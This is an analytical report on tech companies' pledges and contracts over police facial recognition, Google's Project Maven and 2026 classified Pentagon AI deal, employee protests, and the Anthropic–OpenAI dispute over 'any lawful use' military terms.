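IBM returned to government biometrics within about three years. In 2023 The Verge and the British newsroom Liberty Investigates reported that it had signed a £54.7 million contract with the UK Home Office, which runs policing and immigration policy. IBM was to build a platform that immigration officers and police would use to match fingerprints and, in later stages, faces. The company replied that the platform was not general-purpose facial recognition, could not take in video and was not for mass surveillance.

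In his letter, Krishna said that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition products and that it opposed mass surveillance. If IBM's description of the platform is accurate, the contract broke neither commitment. But few people who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving facial recognition would have expected it to build a face-matching system for police.

Microsoft tightened its rules in June 2022, announcing that customers would need its approval to use facial recognition and that it would retire features that guessed a person's emotions, gender or age. This product change removed from general sale the gender classification that Microsoft had made much more accurate after *Gender Shades*. In 2024 it also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, for facial recognition. This extended the 2020 pledge to a kind of AI that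 Microsoft had not been selling when it made the pledge.

Microsoft's pledge has been easy to keep because it applies until Congress passes the national law that Smith asked for. Congress never passed one, so Microsoft has not had to decide whether to resume sales, whereas Amazon had to decide after one year.

### Who supplied the police

Police had plenty of other suppliers before June 2020. Dastin listed France's Idemia, Japan's NEC and Israel's AnyVision among the established and newer sellers in 2019. Even the police in Gresham, Oregon, near Amazon's best-known police customer, had bought similar technology from another company in April 2018, a month before the ACLU published its emails.

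Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements* summarized Wall Street Journal reporting that NEC, Clearview AI and the smaller company Ayonix would keep selling to police after the three announcements. Clearview had 2,400 active accounts at law enforcement agencies, though some were free trials. A researcher at Georgetown University's privacy center said that companies most people had never heard of held most police contracts. Federal agencies expected little disruption. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, was not using software from any of the companies that had announced halts in its airport tests.

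The halts displaced police business to other vendors only in a limited sense. Police continued to use facial recognition, but mostly from companies that already supplied it. Microsoft had no US police departments as customers, and EFF corrected a post that had called it one of the largest suppliers. No publicly available data shows a large group of police customers leaving IBM or Amazon for competitors.

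The best argument that the halts mattered is that without the moratorium, Amazon might have brought facial recognition to many police departments that had never used it. Detroit's police spent an estimated $1.8 million on their system between 2017 and 2021, far more than a small department could afford. Amazon was offering searches for a few dollars a month to anyone with a cloud account, and its sales staff already dealt with local governments. But Clearview was also easy to try, and its 2,400 accounts suggest that police did not need Amazon to get access. Smith had warned of this in 2020, saying that responsible companies could "cede this market to those who are not prepared to take a stance".

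Immigration enforcement shows how large the remaining market is. The news site 404 Media reported in September 2025 that ICE had spent nearly $4 million on Clearview's technology. ICE also uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people it suspects of immigration violations and, increasingly, protesters. Biometric Update reported that the app relies on technology from NEC, which defended police use of thoroughly tested systems in 2020.

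New sellers are still entering the market. Kimery (2026) reported in *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* that in September 2026 Vidizmo was advertising software that could add facial recognition to footage exported from Flock cameras. Many US police departments use these cameras to read license plates. A department could therefore buy cameras to read plates and later add face searches from a different company.

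### The case for police use, and the wrongful arrests

Police mostly defend facial recognition as a source of leads. Washington County deputies used it to identify burglary suspects from store cameras, according to Identity Week's *ACLU asks Amazon to stop selling face recognition tech to police*. Detroit police used it in 117 investigations in 2020 and considered it crucial against violent crime. Austrian police ran 581 searches and identified 83 suspects, about one for every seven searches.

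Such numbers do not show how many cases police would have solved without the software. Tracol cites the US Commission on Civil Rights for the conclusion that the software's benefits to law enforcement lack clear quantifiable evidence. Companies that make the software and departments that buy it could publish better figures, such as how often a match leads to a conviction and how often it identifies the wrong person.

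The harm is easier to document in individual cases. In January 2025 The Washington Post identified eight people in the United States, seven of them Black, whom police had wrongfully arrested after facial recognition matches. The investigation found that police had failed to check alibis in six of the cases and to collect key evidence in five. In one case they ignored DNA and fingerprints that pointed to somebody else (summarized in Lazzaro, 2025, *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*). The ACLU filed two more wrongful-arrest lawsuits in 2026, in Maryland and Florida (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*).

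The count of eight wrongful arrests is a minimum, because most departments do not have to report their use of the software, and prosecutors often do not tell defendants about it because they treat a match as a lead rather than evidence. The count is also small compared with the number of searches. New York City's police alone reportedly used facial recognition 22,000 times between 2017 and 2021. Nobody can calculate a reliable rate of wrongful arrest from these figures, since the searches and the arrests come from different places and years.

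James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, blamed the officers for one of the arrests, that of Robert Williams, a Black man. "It wasn't facial recognition that failed," Craig told *60 Minutes*, calling the investigation horrible. The Post's findings partly support Craig, because basic police work would have cleared several of the suspects. But the software had given officers the wrong suspect to begin with, and officers also described uncertain results as a "100% match". More accurate software would reduce such mistakes, but it wouldn't stop officers from trusting it too much. It also wouldn't satisfy people who object to police tracking the public at all.

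### Whether research changed

IBM came closest to changing its research. *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2020) excerpts a Verge article reporting that IBM would no longer develop or research the technology. But in his letter, Krishna promised only that IBM would stop offering general-purpose products, and the later British contract suggests that IBM kept or could acquire the skills to build matching systems. Amazon and Microsoft promised nothing about research.

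Microsoft had already withdrawn a major research dataset, MS-Celeb-1M, in 2019, after the artist Adam Harvey and the *Financial Times* drew attention to whose photographs it contained and how they were collected. Microsoft had released the dataset in 2016, with about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, gathered from the web without their consent. It called these people celebrities, but they included journalists and academics, some of them critics of surveillance.

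By then researchers around the world had copies. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or one of two other datasets of people. They found that researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, often through cleaned-up versions that other groups had made and shared. Models already trained on the photographs also remained available. A company cannot recall downloaded data the way it can cut off customers of its cloud service. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend that creators control how others may use a dataset from the start and that conferences and journals help enforce the limits.

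The wider field had been moving toward surveillance for decades. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (*Nature*, 2025), Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues traced papers on computer vision, the branch of AI that analyzes images, to the patents that cited them. The number of papers linked to surveillance-enabling patents was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s. Most of the papers and patents dealt with human bodies or body parts, although some called people "objects". Kalluri and colleagues conclude that this work is normal across the field and not confined to a few rogue organizations.

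The comparison stops before the 2020 pledges, so it cannot show whether they had any effect. A patent that could enable surveillance may never become a product, or may have harmless uses. But if so much of the field produces work useful for surveillance, three companies' sales policies would be unlikely to change its direction. The best evidence of a change would be the number of people each company employed on facial recognition before and after 2020, but none of the three has published those figures.

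### The law the companies asked for

All three companies wanted Congress to act, and in June 2020 it seemed that Congress might. Members had introduced at least a dozen bills that touched on facial recognition. The Democrats' police reform bill would have limited federal officers' use of the technology and banned it on body cameras, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*.

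IBM still supported the police reform bill in March 2021, when its vice president for government affairs, Padilla (2021), urged Congress to pass it. Padilla's four reasons included easier lawsuits against police and better records of deadly force, but not facial recognition. The House passed the bill that month, but the Senate never did.

Cities and states went further than Congress. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and Portland, Oregon, passed a ban in 2020 that also covered some private businesses. These laws apply to every supplier, so a police department cannot comply by switching from Amazon to NEC. But Lazzaro reports that officers in some places got around a ban by asking another agency to run the search, and New York City's 2021 biometric privacy law exempts government agencies.

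Virginia and New Orleans soon reversed their bans, and Virginia now lets local police run facial recognition searches without a warrant if they reasonably suspect someone of a crime. Amazon's voluntary moratorium has outlasted some legal bans, though the company can end it without a vote or a public hearing.

The European Union considered banning live facial recognition by police in public places. The AI Act it adopted in 2024 bans it only partially, with what Tracol calls many broad exceptions, and police may still search recorded footage under certain conditions. Court rulings have had limited effect too. In 2020 a British appeal court found that the rules in South Wales gave officers too much discretion over where to use live recognition and whom to look for, but police there later resumed using it.

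The United States still has no federal law on police use of facial recognition. On September 25, 2026, five Democratic members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would stop federal agencies from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance unless Congress authorized a particular system, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). The bill would also withhold some federal grants from states that don't pass similar bans, which would cover the local police departments at the center of the 2018 campaign.

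## Google, Project Maven and military AI, 2018 to 2026

Google's employees opposed a military contract, Project Maven, in spring 2018. Google agreed to let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, whereas Amazon kept selling to police that year despite its employees' objections. Google withdrew its promise in 2025, and in 2026 it let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, although hundreds of employees had asked it to refuse.

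### What Google did for Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody looked at the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

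Google joined Project Maven in late 2017 and supplied image-recognition software that labeled buildings and other objects in drone video so that Air Force analysts could identify targets. The software used machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from many examples.

Google kept its Project Maven contract quiet. When the news came out, the company told employees that the project was worth "only" $9 million. The Intercept reported that later leaks showed senior executives thought Maven could bring in $250 million a year and lead to other defense contracts.

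### The protest and the 2018 pledge

The Intercept and the technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in Maven in March 2018. In April thousands of employees signed a petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (quoted in *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, In These Times). *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) says dozens of employees resigned in May, though The Intercept mentions only several.

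On June 1 Google announced that it would let the contract run out in March 2019. Six days later it published its AI Principles, which set out seven aims and ruled out four kinds of AI. These included weapons and other technology made or used mainly to injure people or directly help injure them, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". But Google planned to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

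The employees got their first demand and a weaker version of their second. The ban they wanted on "warfare technology" would have covered much of what an army buys, but Google only ruled out products whose main purpose was to injure people. That rule could be read as either allowing or forbidding software that finds objects in drone video. Still, Google promised that the principles would govern its research as well as its products, which made the pledge broader than a sales policy.

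Google also kept a small role in Maven. In a 2019 email that The Intercept obtained, Kent Walker, a senior vice president, wrote that the company taking over the work would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new company. Google had stopped building AI for drones, but it may still have earned money from running this AI on its servers.

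### How Maven grew without Google

Palantir became the project's main industry partner soon after Google left. Besides labelling video, its platform, Maven Smart System, combines drone and satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user picks a target, and the system compares the time, distance and fuel for each weapon that could reach it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved the information between them by hand.

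CSIS cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers using the platform matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the US military used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

| Date | Contract or status | Users of Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google's Maven contract, worth $9 million | The platform did not yet exist |
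| May 2024 | Palantir wins a five-year contract for the platform | Thousands planned, at five military commands |
| May 2025 | The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passes $1 billion | More than 20,000 |
| Spring 2026 | The Pentagon orders that the platform become a permanent program | About 80,000, by CSIS's estimate |
| September 2026 | | More than 100,000 |

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports the 2024 contract, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives the latest count of users.

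Published totals for Palantir's Maven work differ by a factor of ten. The lower total, about $1.3 billion, fits the contract ceiling that CSIS describes. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may order, which can be much more than it has spent. The contract covered Palantir's Maven work in general, and the Pentagon added Maven Smart System to it in the fall of 2025. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* puts "Palantir's Maven investment" at $13 billion without explaining what that includes. A misplaced decimal point seems the most likely explanation, since the Pentagon's whole budget request for the platform in fiscal 2027 was $2.3 billion, and that also covered a second system, the Joint Fires Network.

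On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record", meaning an approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. That makes the system harder for a later official to drop. In August, *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026) reported a further commitment to Palantir.

The work therefore moved almost entirely to other companies. The protest may have delayed the Pentagon somewhat, as one member of the Maven team believes, but the program easily survived the loss of Google. The protest changed which company earned the money and which engineers did the work. That mattered for an employee who did not want to help select targets, even if it made no difference to people in the areas where the drones flew.

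### How long the pledge held

Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles on February 4, 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". The pledge had lasted just under six years and eight months. It was durable in the sense used here because it stayed in place long after the public attention of 2018 had faded, though Google could delete it without outside approval.

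During those years the pledge kept Google from renewing its specialized work on Maven. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the pledge also led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2018. Google still took on some military business. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021. Google has said this work is not directed at sensitive or classified military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. In December 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

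The 2018 protest still affected Google's standing with some Pentagon officials after the pledge ended. *The New York Times* reported in March 2026 that these officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had once dropped a contract under staff pressure. Turner, who quotes the report, was then trying to stop Google from signing a new military contract and writes that this effort may have made the Pentagon more hesitant. A campaign can thus make a company less attractive to a buyer years later, even when its managers want the sale.

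But the reluctance did not last long. In December 2025 the Pentagon chose Gemini for GenAI.mil, a service for its roughly three million staff. In March 2026 the Pentagon added AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, on unclassified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said it would start there because most users were on those networks, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret", according to Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026).

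### The drone contest that Google left

Google did withdraw from one military project after it removed the pledge. The project was a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that would turn a commander's spoken orders, such as "left", into instructions for a swarm of autonomous drones. Later stages of the contest included "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". Google submitted one of the successful entries but withdrew a few weeks later, on February 11, 2026.

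UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints a Bloomberg investigation, cites internal records showing that Google withdrew after an ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said it wanted to focus on work where its models are most effective. Some employees on the project were disappointed.

Public pressure is an unlikely cause, because outsiders did not learn of the entry until late April. But the 2018 protest may have had an indirect influence. Google set up several internal review bodies after Maven, and a review apparently stopped this project a year after Google dropped its written ban. If so, the review bodies were a more lasting result of the protest than the pledge. The contest continued, with OpenAI, Palantir and Elon Musk's xAI among the competitors.

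### The classified contract of April 2026

On April 27, 2026, more than 580 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, and about a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation. At 4 p.m. that day, Google signed a deal allowing its AI to be used in classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

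Google had accepted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government buyer use an AI model for any legal purpose. The contract includes a statement that the system "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". The contract does not define appropriate oversight, and lawyers who have studied the wording think the Pentagon has no duty to follow the statement.

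Two other features weaken Google's control. The Pentagon can ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings and filters. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads this as an obligation to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Classified networks are also cut off from the public internet, so Google cannot see what soldiers ask its models or what they do with the answers. The employees had anticipated this problem in their letter, arguing that Google could avoid being associated with such harms only by rejecting all classified work.

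In 2018 Google's engineers had built software specifically for drones. Now the company was offering access to Gemini, a general-purpose model it already sold to businesses and consumers. Even the old pledge might not have clearly forbidden this, since Gemini's main purpose is not to injure people. A promise about what a company designs gives less protection when buyers can use the same product for many purposes.

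### Google's defense

Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Google was giving the Pentagon access to existing models rather than building custom ones, and called this "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Another spokesperson, Jenn Crider, said Google was one of a broad group of AI companies supporting national security. Crider added that Google still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports these remarks.

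Turner's essay recounts a broader case that Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, made to employees. Hassabis argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail over authoritarian ones. He said that Google's principles had not really changed and that it would still take on only projects whose benefits substantially outweigh their harms. He also argued that responsible people do more good by staying involved in decisions than by relying on a governance board, which might fail in a crisis anyway.

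By this argument, the military will buy from someone less careful if Google stays away. Microsoft's president gave a similar warning about facial recognition. Maven offers some support, since the work went to a company with far fewer doubts about it after Google left. The drone contest does too, since Google's reviewers seem to have objected to a project that several rivals were happy to pursue. CSIS also thinks that software like Maven's can speed up targeting without making judgments worse if analysts check the results.

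But a careful supplier can make a difference only if it has some say in how the customer uses its product. Under the 2026 contract, Google has no veto over lawful operations and few ways to learn about them. Turner objects that Hassabis was in a position to influence decisions throughout, yet the contract still contained no binding limits. Turner also argues that Google could supply some uses and refuse others, rather than either arming autocracies' rivals without conditions or not helping at all. Hassabis might answer that his influence prevented something worse. Turner concedes this is possible, but nobody outside the negotiations can check it.

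### One employee's campaign

Turner resigned in anger, and the essay recounts first-hand some private conversations that others may remember differently. It is useful mainly because it describes a deliberate attempt to find out what kind of pressure still worked.

In January 2026, after federal immigration officers had killed two people, Turner began a campaign by looking into Google's cloud sales to the Department of Homeland Security. When the Pentagon started demanding "any lawful use" clauses, Turner shifted the campaign to military AI. Turner expected petitions, sit-ins and even the loss of 100 ordinary engineers to fail, and so planned to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, to threaten to leave. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

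About 250 employees signed a petition to Dean within a day or two. In March Dean joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was suing after the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" for refusing the same terms. Turner then wrote 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight rules, under which a review body led by the chief scientist would examine military contracts. A yearly report to all AI staff would disclose any cases where executives overruled the review body. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy employees. Turner writes that they never gave a verdict. Senior managers meanwhile assured Turner that Google would not sign an unrestricted deal.

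The plan followed Hirschman's point about complaints from people who could leave, but it needed someone willing to threaten to leave. Turner saw no sign that Dean did so, though an outsider to those conversations cannot be certain. It is therefore unclear whether a credible threat from one indispensable scientist would have stopped the contract.

### The resignations

Turner left after the contract was signed. In June a Google director resigned. The headline of Collins (2026) quotes the director's accusation: *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Two more DeepMind employees resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control how the Pentagon used its AI and only a limited ability to see that use. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, objected to Google's work for both the US and Israeli militaries. *Google Staff Resign In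 Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the BBC's report at length.

Liguori had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, not on weapons. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and vacation days. Her case shows how a general-purpose technology can draw more employees into a dispute. In 2018 an engineer could avoid Maven by staying off the project, but anyone who improves Gemini now may also be improving what the Pentagon uses.

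Dean left in August, and Turner added a note to the essay welcoming the decision as consistent with the 2018 pledge, while acknowledging that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon. Other explanations are at least as plausible, so counting Dean among the protest resignations would overstate the protest. Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman the day Dean left, and Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, traces the upheaval at DeepMind to problems with its models and exhausted staff.

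None of these departures made Google change the contract. One current DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people committed to the laboratory's original mission might leave, but that younger recruits could replace them. According to Turner, DeepMind's cofounders sold it to Google in 2014 on the promise that its AI would never serve military purposes. Such a turnover would therefore complete a change in what staff expect of the laboratory.

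### Why staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in dispute | Image recognition for drone video | Access to general-purpose models |
| Value of the contract | $9 million | Reportedly an addition to a $200 million contract |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 580 at first, later around 1,000 |
| Other companies | Several had wanted the contract | OpenAI and xAI had already signed |
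| Cost of refusing | Lost revenue | Lost revenue and possible retaliation |

Layoffs are the most common explanation. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told *Fortune* that cost-cutting had weakened technology workers and that companies now hope AI can replace engineers. In 2020, Belfield had expected a similar loss of bargaining power. Employees are worried about layoffs. In July 2026, union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026).

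That petition also shows the limits of fear as an explanation. Frightened employees still signed it, and it drew over four times as many signatures as the letter about classified work. Asking for job security may feel safer than accusing management of wrongdoing, but some employees probably cared less about the Pentagon than about their jobs, or supported the contract.

Google has also made it harder for staff to organize. Laura Nolan said that after Maven the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told *Fortune* that many colleagues did not know about the 2026 contract because Google had never clearly announced it. The restrictions seem to have been only partly effective. A message in DeepMind's discussion channel drew more than 125 supportive reactions, and Turner used the list of people who had reacted to find signatories.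 However, employees connected mostly within one laboratory, whereas the 2018 protest had spread across the company.

The timing also differed. In 2018 Google had a contract due to end within a year, so it could satisfy the staff by not renewing it. In 2026 employees who learned of the negotiations had about two months to stop an agreement whose terms they had not seen.

The money probably mattered less than the table suggests. *The Pentagon's New AI Deal with Google* (Knowledge Hub Media, 2026) gives the $200 million figure and credits it to the trade publication eWeek. That is much more than $9 million, but less than the $250 million a year that executives had hoped to earn from Maven. It is also under a tenth of one percent of the $240 billion backlog of orders that Pichai announced at Google's cloud conference in April 2026. If Google gave up similar potential revenue in 2018, the size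 of this contract can't explain why it refused to do so again, unless it expected much more military work to follow.

Rivals' military contracts meant that refusing would do less for Google's reputation in 2026 than it had in 2018. The Pentagon could replace Google in both years, and it did after 2018. But in 2018 the headlines were about Google, and ending the contract stopped that coverage. By April 2026 OpenAI had already drawn most of the public anger over such deals. Critics could accuse Google of following the industry, which is less embarrassing than being singled out. The anonymous researcher thought management hoped people had "moved on".

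Government pressure was the other large change. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to accept "any lawful use" of its AI, and Turner points to a January memo that gave all the Pentagon's AI contractors until July 8 to accept that term. Google, which was also fighting antitrust cases, had reason to fear similar treatment. In Luders's terms, Google now had much more to lose by conceding to its staff, who could disrupt it less than before, and a target in that position resists.

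However, much of Google's return to military work came before the threats. Google won its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022, removed the weapons pledge in early 2025 and supplied GenAI.mil that December. It also left the drone contest without any known penalty. Government pressure therefore explains the contract's lack of binding limits better than it explains Google's decision to seek military customers. Management had wanted that business for years, and by 2026 employees no longer had enough influence to prevent it.

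### What Google's staff have tried since

Some DeepMind employees now want formal powers that do not depend on a shortage of engineers. Beatrice Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reports that staff in Britain voted in May 2026 to seek a union. After talks with Google stalled, two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee on November 12 to order a ballot, which would be legally binding on the company. Google replied that it respected employees' right to decide and had acted in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

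Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that union organizers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including technology that lets armies automate killing. The union would represent 1,000 to 1,200 people, depending on the report. If it won that right, an engineer could decline military work without resigning, though Google could still assign the work to someone else or to an office outside Britain.

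Employees have had one recent success on a narrower issue. When Liguori resigned, she said her contract barred her from criticizing Google for life. Breese reported that by early November she had helped force the company to reverse its position on gagging former staff. The change may make it easier for people who leave to tell the public what Google is building, but it does not restrict what the company sells to militaries.

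## The 2026 ChatGPT boycott over OpenAI's Pentagon contract

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon run its models on classified networks. Hours earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using models from Anthropic, a rival that had refused to drop two limits on military use. OpenAI's contract angered its customers, who deleted the ChatGPT app in large numbers. OpenAI responded within days by publishing stricter wording on surveillance, but it kept the contract. Google's classified contract that April mainly angered its own staff.

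### The Pentagon's clause and Anthropic's refusal

In a January 9 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the military needed models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

Anthropic had such constraints. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for them to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. When the Pentagon asked it in fall 2025 to remove all remaining limits, Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous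 warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, might one day be critical to national defense. But he considered current models too unreliable for them, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on improving reliability.

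Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the rules. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that both of Anthropic's categories had considerable gray areas, and that the military could not negotiate every use with the company or have Claude unexpectedly block an application.

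Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, gave a more specific reason. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made Michael doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Press reports in the court record connect the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the episode.

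The Pentagon's argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. Some critics of military AI share the concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept it was worrying that companies were making decisions about warfare that are the duty of states. But if the Pentagon wanted neither of the banned uses, Anthropic's limits would have constrained it little in practice. The two sides disagreed mostly about who should decide and whether existing law was strict enough.

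Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk", which lets the government shut a company out of defense contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that together the threats implied Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

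Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump announced the government-wide ban. Hegseth then announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

### OpenAI's contract and its amendment

OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it signed the contract because it believed the US military needed strong AI models and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms, and it opposed labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

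OpenAI also said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI would supply them only through the cloud and run the safety software itself. OpenAI staff with security clearances would also stay involved. OpenAI argued that these measures protected people better than a written usage policy alone.

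Many customers were unconvinced. On March 2 OpenAI published additional wording, which left much of the contract as it was:

| Subject | Contract of February 27 | Wording published on March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", "consistent with applicable laws" |
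| Personal data bought from companies | No mention | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans with such data |
| The National Security Agency (NSA) and other Pentagon intelligence agencies | No exclusion; intelligence work must follow existing law and have a foreign intelligence purpose | OpenAI reports a Pentagon assurance that they will not use the service without a new agreement |
| Domestic law enforcement | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit | No change |
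| Autonomous weapons | The models may not direct them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |

The new wording closed a gap. The original contract restricted only the monitoring of "private information", which left location, browsing and financial records from data brokers "up for grabs", according to Axios' *Scoop*. Amodei had warned about these records.

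The word "intentionally" leaves a different gap. An analyst using the system to follow a foreign suspect might also collect information about hundreds of Americans without intending to spy on any of them. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that AI could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the Pentagon must obey both the law and the ban, or that the ban goes no further than the law, so that any surveillance a court or statute allows is still permitted. The sentence about purchased data supports the stricter reading, because buying such data is often legal and a ban that only repeated the law would add little. But a government lawyer could argue for the weaker reading. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports that critics question whether the limits hold under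 existing laws and policies.

The weapons clause depends partly on rules that the Pentagon writes itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not weaken the contract. However, the published text gives a date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" with no date. The missing date took on practical importance in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days.

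OpenAI's stronger protection is technical. It does not install its models on drones or other equipment in the field, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself. A model in the cloud could still help people choose targets, and neither version of the contract forbids this.

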